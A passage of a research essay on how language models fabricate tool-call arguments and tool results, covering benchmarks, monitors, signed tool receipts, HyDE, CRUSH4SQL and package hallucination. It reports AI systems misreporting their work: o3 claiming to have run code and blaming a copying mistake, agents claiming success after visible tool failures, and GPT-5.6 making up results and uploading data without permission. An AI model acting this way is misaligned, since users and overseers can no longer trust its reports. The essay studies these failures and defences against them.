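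A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 cases. It never invented the required quotation, because that field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available". When Usman supplied the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals were not just excessive caution.

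Fixed lists therefore had opposite effects in the two experiments. A list of stations stopped the model from inventing one in the factory, but a list of moods made it choose one without evidence in the support tickets. The effect depended on whether the right answer was on the list and the model could find it. If someone asked about a painting station in a factory that had none, a field restricted to S1 to S6 would make the model give a real but irrelevant identifier instead of an obviously false one.

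Adding "insufficient evidence" to the list of allowed values is an easy improvement, but many models rarely use it. Usman tested five small open models with constrained decoding that always allowed this value. In 203 trials, they used it 12 times, always for how controversial the post was, after inventing the mood, themes and quotation. Telling models not to infer people's feelings worked in prose, but it made no difference for four of the six models tested when they had to fill in required fields.

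Usman's test covers only two invented situations, and several of the models it tested now have successors. But a developer can easily repeat it by giving a model a form and withholding the facts needed to fill it in.

### Whether models ask for what is missing

If a request lacks a necessary fact, the model can usually ask for it. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four moves: answer directly, call a tool, ask the user, or say that the request cannot be met. On a benchmark of these decisions, the rate of unsupported tool calls was 10% for Claude Sonnet 4, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 95% for one Qwen3 model.

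Training a model to call fewer tools can make it invent answers instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut unsupported calls by a small Qwen3 model from 41% to 6%, but the rate at which it wrongly answered without a tool rose from 17% to 25%. The model also became more confident when it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues changed the reward so that the model had to be more certain of correct decisions than of wrong ones. This cut unsupported calls less, to 18%, but also reduced wrong direct answers to 5%.

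The possible damage from a wrong call should also affect the decision. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a guess needs a higher chance of being right when errors carry a larger penalty. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on vague instructions for managing computer systems and found that the possible damage hardly affected how often they acted. They acted in 65.5% of the runs where a mistake would do limited damage and in 64.0% of those where the damage would be broad or irreversible. Missing information had a larger effect, with the rate falling from 72.3% to 58.5% as instructions became vaguer.

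The most active system in that study, built on DeepSeek-v4, acted in 83% of runs. It completed the most tasks safely (36.8%) but acted on the wrong target in 31.8% of runs. Counting only successes would favour it, for the same reason that accuracy benchmarks favour models that guess.

Newer models do not ask users for missing details much more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left out some of their requirements when looking for information. Only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of these cases. Of the 609 questions asked by all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

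### The argument from execution

These cases suggest an argument against fabrication in tool calls. The communicative benefits that defenders claim for fabrication all depend on a listener who can interpret, doubt or reply to a statement. The program that runs a tool call does none of these things unless someone has written code for it. It treats "Bergen" as the city whether the user named it or the model made it up. An invented value therefore brings no communicative benefit and only changes what the program does.

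This explains why Sui and colleagues' defence of hallucination does not carry over to tool calls. "BOND-1" was coherent with the rest of the factory report and sounded more natural than "S4". Neither quality helped the database find the station, and they may have made the mistake harder for a person to spot.

The argument applies only to the fields of a tool call that a program interprets, because some fields contain prose for people. A tool for sending email typically takes an address, a subject and a message. The mail server uses the address to deliver the email, but the message is for the recipient, so an invented anecdote there has the same effect it would have in a chat.

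An invented value can also be useful without communicating anything. In Chethan's system, a call with "BOND-1" returns an error that lists the real stations, and the model then chooses the right one. The wrong guess works as a probe, like a failed candidate in FunSearch. But the benefit comes from the software that checks the guess, and a call asking for the list of stations would have given the same information.

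*EVA-Bench* (2026), a method for evaluating voice assistants, treats an invented value as most serious when the tool creates, changes or cancels something, even if the call succeeds. It is more lenient with tools that only look something up, provided the call fails harmlessly, the assistant corrects itself and no false information reaches the user. The factory call only read from a database, but it would not qualify because the user received a false report.

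### Defaults, placeholders and approval

An assistant that fills in a missing detail from common knowledge is inferring it rather than fabricating it, and people expect assistants to do this. Someone who asks about the weather in San Francisco does not want to be asked which state it is in, and in Anthropic's own example the call contains "San Francisco, CA". *UniACE* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it scores calls with missing information. A model passes if it asks for the value or correctly infers it from the context, and fails if it invents one.

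The boundary between inferring a value and inventing one is not always clear. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* tells developers that Claude Opus is much more likely to ask for a missing value, while Claude Sonnet may infer "a reasonable value". A city might be reasonable if the user mentioned an hour ago that they live there, but unreasonable if the model chose it because many people ask about its weather. Such a guess is sometimes right, but nothing in the conversation supports it.

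A true default is safer because the developer chooses it in advance. The model leaves the field empty, and the program uses, say, Celsius. LangChain's *LLM Not Following Nested Tool Schema?*, a support page for a popular programming toolkit, warns that OpenAI's strict mode does not accept fields with default values in the toolkit's usual format. But a field can still allow an explicit empty value, which the program can then replace with the default. The record of the call will show that nobody supplied the value, which an invented "celsius" would hide.

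Another objection is that a model can invent a value and mark it as a placeholder. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that flag their assumptions and proceed from those that treat unsupported information as fact. A flagged assumption is not a hallucination, and it can be useful in a draft that a person will finish.

In a tool call, a placeholder works only if the program recognises it. GPT-5.5's "no quote available" was honest, but a program that prints the quotation field would display it as the customer's words. An email tool will try to send a message to a made-up address even if the model explained in the chat that the address was only an example. The schema needs a value that means "unknown", and the program needs instructions for handling it. In Usman's support-ticket test, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes returned its own version of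 such a value, a short JSON object with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program could handle that reply if its developer had planned for it.

The last objection is that a person can approve the call before it runs. This weakens the claim that nobody can discount a fabrication, but the person still needs some way to notice it. A manager who sees "station: BOND-1" has little reason to object unless they know the plant's identifiers. A traveller is much more likely to notice a wrong destination.

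Agents also don't always ask for approval, even when the user has requested it. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked a question in 78% of the action tasks where the user had requested a review first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of those where the user had told them to act. An application can avoid relying on the model to ask by blocking certain tools until the user confirms.

People would tire of confirming every call and might soon stop reading the requests. Healy and colleagues propose a detector that uses the model's internal activity as it writes a call and can trigger a block or a request for confirmation. It classified calls correctly 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Methods that ran the model several times and compared the calls were right about 94% of the time and gave almost no false alarms, but they missed between a fifth and just over half of the faulty calls. They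 would probably miss an error like "BOND-1" if the model invented the same name every time.

Showing the user where each value came from is a more direct aid. *EVA-Bench* requires its judges to check whether a value came from the user's words, an earlier tool result, a policy, simple arithmetic or a standard convention before calling it invented. A confirmation screen could label each value with its source in the same way. It would label the date "tomorrow, from your message", and Bergen "assumed" if the user had named no city.

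## False tool results in an agent's final answer

After a tool call, the model usually writes an answer for a person, so an error in its structured output can lead to a false statement that the person believes. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Bergen. The model may request the forecast for Bergamo, in Italy, and report the result, or it may write "Rain tomorrow, with a high of 7°C" without calling the forecasting service. The user cannot tell either answer from a real forecast for Bergen unless it names the wrong city.

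### The effect of one wrong argument

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much damage a single wrong argument does. The study first appeared in April 2026, and a later revision replaced its original measurements with stricter ones. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Except for the calendar, these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could recompute what a correct call would have returned. A rule-based program, called the validator, counted a run as correct only if it passed four checks:

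- **Tools:** the agent made every call the task required.
- **Arguments:** the calls that ran used the right values.
- **State:** any change, such as a new appointment, matched the request.
- **Answer:** the final answer gave the required values, and the correct tool results supported them.

Each model did the same task twice. In one run, the software did not change the model's tool calls. In the other, after the model wrote its first call, the software replaced one important argument with another valid one, such as Manchester instead of London, a different patient's identifier, or a date 180 days away. The model received the result of the altered call and could make more calls, including repeating the original one.

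Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered runs. Only the altered run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the unaltered run in 47, a net increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and none failed the schema check, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. These pairs show more clearly what happens once a wrong value gets through, but they were selected by how the altered run went.

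In 157 of the 286 pairs, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 152 of those the model had written the right argument itself. For example, a model could ask about London, receive Manchester's weather, and continue without repeating the call.

The experiment shows the effect of a wrong argument but not how often models supply one. The error rate in the unaltered runs was high partly because the prompt did not show the models which arguments each tool takes. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in unaltered runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

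Altering the arguments had almost no effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash because it executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to alter. The small effect is therefore not evidence of robustness. The model was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the alterations.

### Why judges and annotators missed the errors

Gurram also scored the same pairs with methods that compare the final answer with a reference text. The panel in the table uses the majority vote of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

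| Scoring method | Rise in errors, all pairs | Rise in errors, altered call ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| Panel of three models | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | +4.6 points | +13.6 points |
| Word matching | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

Most of the difference is due to the reference texts. They described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and contained no values beyond those in the question. A judge could tell whether an answer discussed the weather in Mumbai, but not whether the temperature was right. The panel also marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong whether or not the argument was altered, so few of its verdicts changed.

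Word matching was worse still, because it could accept an answer that shared a single word with the reference. On the same 306 unaltered runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by word matching and 5.6% by the validator. A developer who chose models by their word-matching scores would be rewarding plausible made-up answers.

Three annotators labelled 100 of the altered runs using the same references. They agreed closely with each other (an agreement score of 0.88), but their majority verdict agreed only moderately with the validator (0.53 on the 85 runs it could check). The recomputed tool results supported the validator in 16 of the 18 disagreements and the annotators in none. This test is not fully independent, because the validator relies on the same recomputed results.

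The individual cases are still convincing. In eight of the 18, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, it correctly refused to do something impossible, such as cancelling an event that did not exist, but the annotators marked the refusal wrong because the reference was written as if the action had happened.

Users know what they asked for, but often know no more about the tool's result than these annotators did. Someone who asked about London may notice that a forecast is for Manchester, but it is much harder to notice that a list of medicines belongs to another patient if the answer leaves out the patient identifier.

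### Results from tools that never ran

Gurram also counted how often 13 models reported a tool result without having received one. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These are minimum figures, because the rule used to identify such answers missed about a third of those a model judge flagged.

The software around the models caused much of the problem. It was designed for a model to write either an action, which the software would run, or a final answer, which would end the task. If a model wrote both at once, the software accepted the answer and never ran the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call. The model had written an action and then continued with a likely result, much as it continues "was born on" with a date.

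A developer could prevent most of these cases by making the model stop after it writes an action, or by rejecting a final answer that follows an action the software has not run. The interface can also greatly affect how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called them in 61% of runs with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with the model's built-in format for tool calls. The false results do not seem to be caused by the use of simulated tools. In a separate pilot with four OpenAI models, the rate of confident answers without a successful tool call was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

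Models also claim to have used tools they do not have. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. In another, it gave a large number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

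Like HW's second answer about his children, the excuse protects an earlier falsehood with a new one. Transluce suggested that o3 may have lacked access to its reasoning from earlier turns. If so, it was like the split-brain patient explaining the shovel, because it had to explain its earlier output without the information that led to it.

Some of o3's false claims make little sense as lies. It implied to one user that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. Few users would prefer the slower reading, but a person given the same task might truthfully mention a weekend, so the model may have been continuing the text as a person would have written it. Other cases look more deliberate. Halstead and Westover report that the written reasoning of o3-mini, a smaller model, frequently shows an intention to deceive when it is asked to do certain things it can't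 do. "Confabulation" would be the wrong word for those cases because it implies sincerity.

### When a tool runs but returns nothing usable

A tool can also run but fail to supply the answer. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026). They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as a bank balance, and forced it to call a tool that they had set up to return nothing usable. When the model had instructions typical of a commercial product, 14.1% of its 688 replies either presented a value or gave a false reason for withholding one.

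No final answer contained a false tool result when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but supplied no usable value, the rate ranged from 3.5% for results that broke off early to 45.3% for results that contained "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. These figures include replies that repeated the unusable text as the answer. Such replies are less likely to deceive a customer, who will notice that a balance of "#Zx!!" is wrong but could easily believe an invented $4,182.30.

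Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern with real files and databases. They ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with a planned fault. Partial results led to false answers in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the computer denied permission to read a file. One agent received half the rows of a table, added them up correctly and reported 32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

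Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that an agent accepts faulty data without noticing a problem. When data came back incomplete or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. False answers were 8.3 points more common when models weren't allowed to reason in writing.

### Figures for newer models

Gurram tested no model newer than 2025. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave false answers 19.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V4 5.5%. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. They counted how often a model claimed success anyway under three sets of instructions. The first gave no special guidance, the second told the model to claim only what it had observed, and the third required it to fill in fields for status, evidence, limitation and next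 action.

| Model | No special guidance | Told not to make unsupported claims | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |

The older and much smaller Llama made the fewest false claims without guidance, so greater ability does not guarantee more honest reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Terra as a lower-cost model, so its results may not apply to the strongest models.

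These rates seem to conflict with Sethi and colleagues' finding that a model told of an error never hid it. The difference probably comes from the requests, because some of Zhu and colleagues' users demanded a choice or asked the model to conceal the failure. The three newest models in the table claimed success in 85% of the forced-choice tasks but almost never when the request was neutral. Forced-choice tasks made up a fifth of the test, so they account for 17 percentage points of these models' 28.5% average (0.85 × 20).

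False reports of tool results are probably much rarer in ordinary use. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 of its employees' coding tasks. That category includes making up research results, but also uploading sensitive data without permission. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, but neither figure counts false tool results separately.

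### Giving the model a way to report failure

Zhu and colleagues' four required fields reduced false claims, whereas the required fields in Usman's test increased them. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues' form had a place to say what had gone wrong. Sethi and colleagues achieved a similar result by having the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, which reduced the rate of dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. When they told the model to check the result but didn't require this line, the rate was between 4.5% and 6.5%.

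Every tool in both experiments failed, so a model that always reported failure would have scored perfectly. The experiments therefore can't show whether these instructions also make a model reject good results.

Software can instead detect a problem before the model sees the result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an interface that keeps the tool's original output and, if that output violates an expectation, attaches a record of the expectation and what the software found. If someone has specified the right expectation, this could make a silent failure visible, and models report visible failures more reliably.

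### Checking a report against a record

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes checking the final answer against a signed record of every tool call. Suppose an assistant searches a user's email for messages from Alice:

1. The software runs the search and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the number of results, key facts such as the sender, and digital fingerprints of the input and output.
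2. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one.
3. The model receives the search results and the receipt's number, writes its answer and labels the source of each claim.
4. The software compares the claims with the receipt. If the receipt records three messages and the answer mentions five, the software flags the answer. It also flags a claim that cites a receipt that doesn't exist.

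Basu tested the method on 1,800 scenarios, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the scenarios without errors and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response.

The planted errors were probably easier to catch than real ones. Basu created invented calls by inserting references to call numbers that did not exist, whereas a real model may just state a temperature without citing anything. The method also depends on the model to label its claims, which it did in about 85% to 92% of responses. It treats responses without labels as having no evidence.

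A receipt also proves only that a call ran and what it returned. If the software asked for Manchester's weather, the receipt for Manchester is genuine, and an answer that repeats its temperature passes the check. The search for "BOND-1" did return no rows, so a receipt would support the claim that the database contained no defects for that station. Catching these mistakes requires comparing the call's arguments with the user's request. Gurram tried such a check on recorded runs and found that it separated altered from unaltered calls, but partly because of how the experiment had created the errors.

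A check can also look useful just because it withholds many answers. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped an agent after repeated tool errors or when an answer contained a number missing from every tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks that the validator could score. Without the monitor, the same model had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly, fewer than the 130 or so wrong answers expected among 186 tasks chosen at random.

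### Whether a false report keeps the conversation going

Confabulation may help a person stay in a conversation, and a false tool result similarly gives the user a reply where there might have been only an error message. But a report of a completed action usually ends the exchange, because a user who reads "Your appointment is booked for Tuesday" has little reason to write back. If the agent instead writes "The booking system did not respond. Shall I try again?", the user knows what still needs doing and has a reason to reply.

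Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that reporting failure need not make a reply less helpful. Their annotators judged 74.9% of replies useful when models had no special guidance and 98.8% when models had to fill in the four fields. The annotators followed a fixed rubric, so these figures do not measure how satisfied real users would be. Some users might still prefer to hear that the task had succeeded.

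That preference would not last if they relied on the report. A patient may travel to a clinic that has no record of the appointment, and a programmer who reads that the tests passed may release faulty code without running them. In a conversation between people, a listener can at least try to correct a false explanation, but usually only the software has a record of a tool call, so the user may not learn that a claim about it is false until something goes wrong.

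A false claim to have tested a number does more harm than invented small talk because it gives the user a reason to skip the test. If o3 says it spent the weekend reading, the user may find that friendly or odd, but probably won't act on it.

If the forecasting service is down, the assistant can keep the conversation going without inventing a result. It could write, "I couldn't get tomorrow's forecast, but Bergen is often wet in December, so you may want a coat." The user gets a useful guess and knows to check the forecast before making plans that depend on the weather.

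## Invented features, names and documents that others put to use

Some details that language models invented have led people to build useful things, and two search methods depend on a model making something up. These are the strongest cases for useful fabrication outside storytelling. In each, the benefit comes from what people or software do with the invented content afterwards. A false report of a booked appointment, by contrast, only harms the person who relies on it.

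### A feature that ChatGPT invented

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back, edit and practise. Adrian Holovaty (2025), one of its developers, wrote in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that screenshots of ChatGPT conversations had been appearing in the site's error logs for months. They contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written in ordinary keyboard characters, and the site's scanner could not read it. Holovaty was mystified for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to open a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it.

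Soundslice had never supported this or, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, advertised it. The company considered posting disclaimers but decided to build the importer, which had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty expected to write that year. In a post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison commented that he thought building it was easier than persuading OpenAI to correct ChatGPT.

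People who arrived before the importer existed had opened accounts for nothing. Soundslice spent development time on the feature and, in Holovaty's view, looked bad to people who expected it. Later users gained a working tool, and the company gained a steady stream of new visitors. OpenAI also benefited, because Soundslice's work made ChatGPT's false answer true. Holovaty was happy to help people but felt that "our hand was forced in a weird way". He doesn't report how long the work took or how many people use the importer, so we cannot tell whether building it was worthwhile.

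The failed uploads showed Soundslice that people wanted to hear tablature. But ChatGPT had created part of this demand by writing the tablature and then naming a site to play it. If it had written "Soundslice may be able to play this", fewer people might have tried, but those who did would still have appeared in the logs and would have been less surprised when the upload failed.

Graham King argues more broadly in *AI Hallucinations Are Often Reasonable Suggestions* that people should treat hallucinations as proposals for changing the world. His main example is an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a bereaved passenger he could apply for a reduced fare after booking. King finds the invented policy kinder than the real one and says that a judge upheld it. A Canadian tribunal did make the airline compensate the passenger, but for misinforming him, not because the invented policy was better.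 The airline could have considered the same policy as a suggestion without misleading a customer.

King also compares some hallucinations to children's answers to a trick question. When asked the age of a captain who owns 26 sheep and 10 goats, most children answer 36. That answer is plausible because it follows the usual pattern of school problems, but nobody could improve anything by adopting it.

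### Guessed interfaces as design evidence

Programmers have started to look for such suggestions deliberately. An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions through which other programs use a piece of software. The API of Instant, a database company, had one function, `tx.update`, for both creating and changing records. Niki recounts in *Gaslight-driven development* that language models kept writing `tx.create`, which did not exist, so Instant added it.

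A developer can repeat this as an exercise by giving a model a task with little or no documentation, running it many times and recording which functions it tries to call. If most attempts use the same nonexistent name, the developer can add a function with that name or explain the real one more clearly. Niki argues for the method on the grounds that human programmers who guess wrong usually blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code, so the company never hears about the problem. With a model, the company can see a newcomer's mistakes whenever it wants.

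Models guess most when they cannot have seen an interface. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four models on 100 calls to public software libraries and 100 calls to functions inside a private Huawei project. The models invented 12.75% of the public calls and 85.25% of the private ones. At that rate they are useless as a source of facts about the project, but their guesses may still show what an outsider would expect its functions to be called.

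Giving a model more context does not stop it from guessing. *XREPOTEST* (2026) had models write tests for existing software. In the programming language Go, adding context cut nonexistent packages from 23.2% to 3.9% of the errors in which models invented something, while nonexistent functions in real packages rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show whether the total fell. But even with more context, models that found the right package still invented functions it might plausibly have.

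There is much less evidence that people would make the same guesses. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) compared usability reviews by AI and by people, and found that the AI sometimes had trouble recognising parts of an interface. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) presents its simulated users as support for early design decisions, "not a replacement for human studies". Neither point is about function names. Qi and colleagues' renaming experiment is, and suggests that models make fewer errors when a tool has the name they prefer, but it did not test whether people share that preference.

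A developer could ask programmers who have never used a library to guess its function names, and compare their guesses with the models'. Asking several models is not a good substitute for asking people, because models learn from similar text, and Zhou found that they agree with each other even about made-up concepts.

A common guess can also be the wrong design. Niki accepts that the method fails for anything new and unusual, because a model's guesses follow what other software already does. Adding every guess would leave a library with several names for one operation, and its maintainers would have to document and support them all.

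In this exercise, the developer knows that the calls are guesses, so nobody is misled.

### HyDE: searching with an invented answer

A made-up text can also help software find a real one. Many search systems convert the question and every document into embeddings, then return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. But a question often resembles other questions more than its answer. Developers usually correct this by training the system on many questions paired with the right documents, but those pairs are often unavailable.

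Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings) in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. If a cyclist asks, "Why does my chain slip when I pedal hard?", the method searches with an invented answer to that question.

1. A language model receives the question and an instruction to write a passage that answers it. It writes that a worn chain no longer grips the sprockets, and adds the invented detail that every chain wears out at exactly 1,000 kilometres.
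2. A second model, the encoder, converts the question and the passage into embeddings.
3. The software averages the two. With N invented passages d₁ to d_N, a question q and an encoder f, the average is v = [f(q) + f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)] / (N + 1).
4. The software compares v with the embedding of every real document and returns the closest ones.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Here the first number stands for complaints about cycling and the second for worn parts. The question is (0.9, 0.1), the invented passage is (0.5, 0.9), and their average is (0.7, 0.5). The software scores a match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results.

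| Real document | Embedding | Match with the question alone | Match with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post complaining about a slipping chain | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Repair guide for worn sprockets | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The invented passage moves the repair guide into first place. The cyclist reads the guide and never sees the passage, so its false figure of 1,000 kilometres doesn't mislead anyone. Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to lose most such details, because an embedding compresses a text.

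They tested HyDE on two sets of web searches, from 2019 and 2020. The scores below measure the ranking of the first ten results on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Search method | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| Encoder without labelled training pairs | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| The same encoder with HyDE | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Encoder trained on labelled pairs | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| Trained encoder with HyDE, passages by GPT-3 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
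| Trained encoder with HyDE, passages by the smaller Flan-T5 | 60.2 | 62.1 |

HyDE greatly improved search results with the untrained encoder, but with a trained one, passages from the weaker language model made results slightly worse. Gao and colleagues recommend the method mainly for new search systems, and expect trained systems to take over most queries as records of real searches accumulate.

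These gains do not show that invention is the cause. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suspected that the models had already learned much of what the search was supposed to find. They used HyDE to look for evidence about factual claims, and had a language model check whether each "hypothetical" passage contained a sentence that followed from the real evidence. With passages by GPT-4o-mini, this was so for 83.5% of the claims in FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia, and for 59.1% in SciFact, which uses scientific abstracts. The next table gives the share of the correct evidence that appeared in the first five results.

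| Search | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Without HyDE, all claims | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| With HyDE, all claims | 37.3% | 61.2% |
| With HyDE, passage contains a supported sentence | 40.0% | 68.4% |
| With HyDE, passage contains none | 23.4% | 50.8% |

When the passage contained nothing that the evidence supported, HyDE did worse than plain search did overall. The invented text may have misdirected the search, but the comparison is uneven because the plain-search figures cover all claims, and the evidence for claims a model knows nothing about may be obscure and hard to find by any method. The pattern still held, on average, across seven models and three collections, which suggests that HyDE can work despite false details but gains mainly from true ones. It would then help least with new or obscure subjects, where searchers most need help.

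Later researchers have tried to rely less on invented text. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) has a language model judge which real documents are relevant and uses those to guide the search.

### CRUSH4SQL: searching with an invented database

Kothyari, Dhingra and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to databases in *CRUSH4SQL*. A model can answer a question in plain English by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language, but it needs the schema, which lists the database's tables and the columns in each. A large database may have thousands of columns, too many to give to the model with every question.

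Suppose someone asks, "Which employee received the most awards in evaluations?"

1. A language model that has not seen the database invents a minimal schema for the question, such as `Employee(name, employee id)` and `Evaluations(employee id, awards)`.
2. The software combines each invented column with the question and converts the result into an embedding.
3. It finds the real columns closest to each invented one. "Evaluations.awards" might lead to a real column called "staff_reviews.prize_count".
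4. It selects a small set of real columns that covers all the invented ones. Rare matches count for more than generic columns such as "name", and in two of the three test collections so do columns from linked tables.
5. A second model receives only the selected columns and writes the query.

The table compares CRUSH4SQL with the best ordinary search when each could return only ten columns. For SocialDB, which holds a country's social and economic statistics, the figures are for database tables instead of columns.

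| Collection | Size | Needed items found by ordinary search | Needed items found by CRUSH4SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiderUnion | 4,502 columns | 77% | 83% |
| BirdUnion | 798 columns | 56% | 71% |
| SocialDB | More than 17,000 columns | 49% | 58% |

On SpiderUnion, the better selection raised the share of SQL queries that returned the right result from 53% to 60%. SocialDB had only 77 questions, so its figures are less certain, and the advantage there disappeared when both methods could return 100 columns.

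The invented schema could also make the search less accurate. In the main tests, the model was given six worked examples, which Kothyari and colleagues had written while looking at the correct tables. Without examples, and with only three columns allowed, CRUSH4SQL found 33% of the needed SocialDB tables, while ordinary search found 39%. The model's guesses were thus most useful when it had examples of good schemas to follow.

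Part of the benefit does not require an invented schema. In another test, the model only described the information it needed, for example "age of club members", without claiming that any particular tables exist. This found 80% of the needed columns on SpiderUnion, about half of the improvement from 77% to 83%.

CRUSH4SQL looks for the nearest real name, whereas the factory tool searched for exactly "BOND-1". It passes on only columns that exist, but these may be irrelevant, since there is a nearest match even when the database has nothing to do with the question.

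### Invented software packages

Invented names are more dangerous when software looks them up in a registry that anyone can add to. Programmers install ready-made software packages by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can notice the name and publish harmful software under it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. The next programmer who follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's software and sees no error.

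In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and checked the packages they recommended against package registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for nonexistent packages, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

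The risk depends on whether a model repeats its inventions. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Choosing only the most probable tokens did not solve the problem, since the invented name was often the most probable one.

In an early test, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models often invented, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Download counts can include automated copying, so fewer than 30,000 people may have followed a false suggestion.

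In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the measurement with the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024. Open models had done worse in the earlier test, but the one open model in this test, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the others. None of the five could look packages up during the test, and stronger models have since overtaken them all.

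Many smaller models still invent far more package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, which fell to 11.5% when the models could use retrieved information. DoLa, which compares a model's layers, raised the rate to 32.3%. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studies the same problem in Rust. In Go, where package names are often web addresses, *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses that models wrote did not exist.

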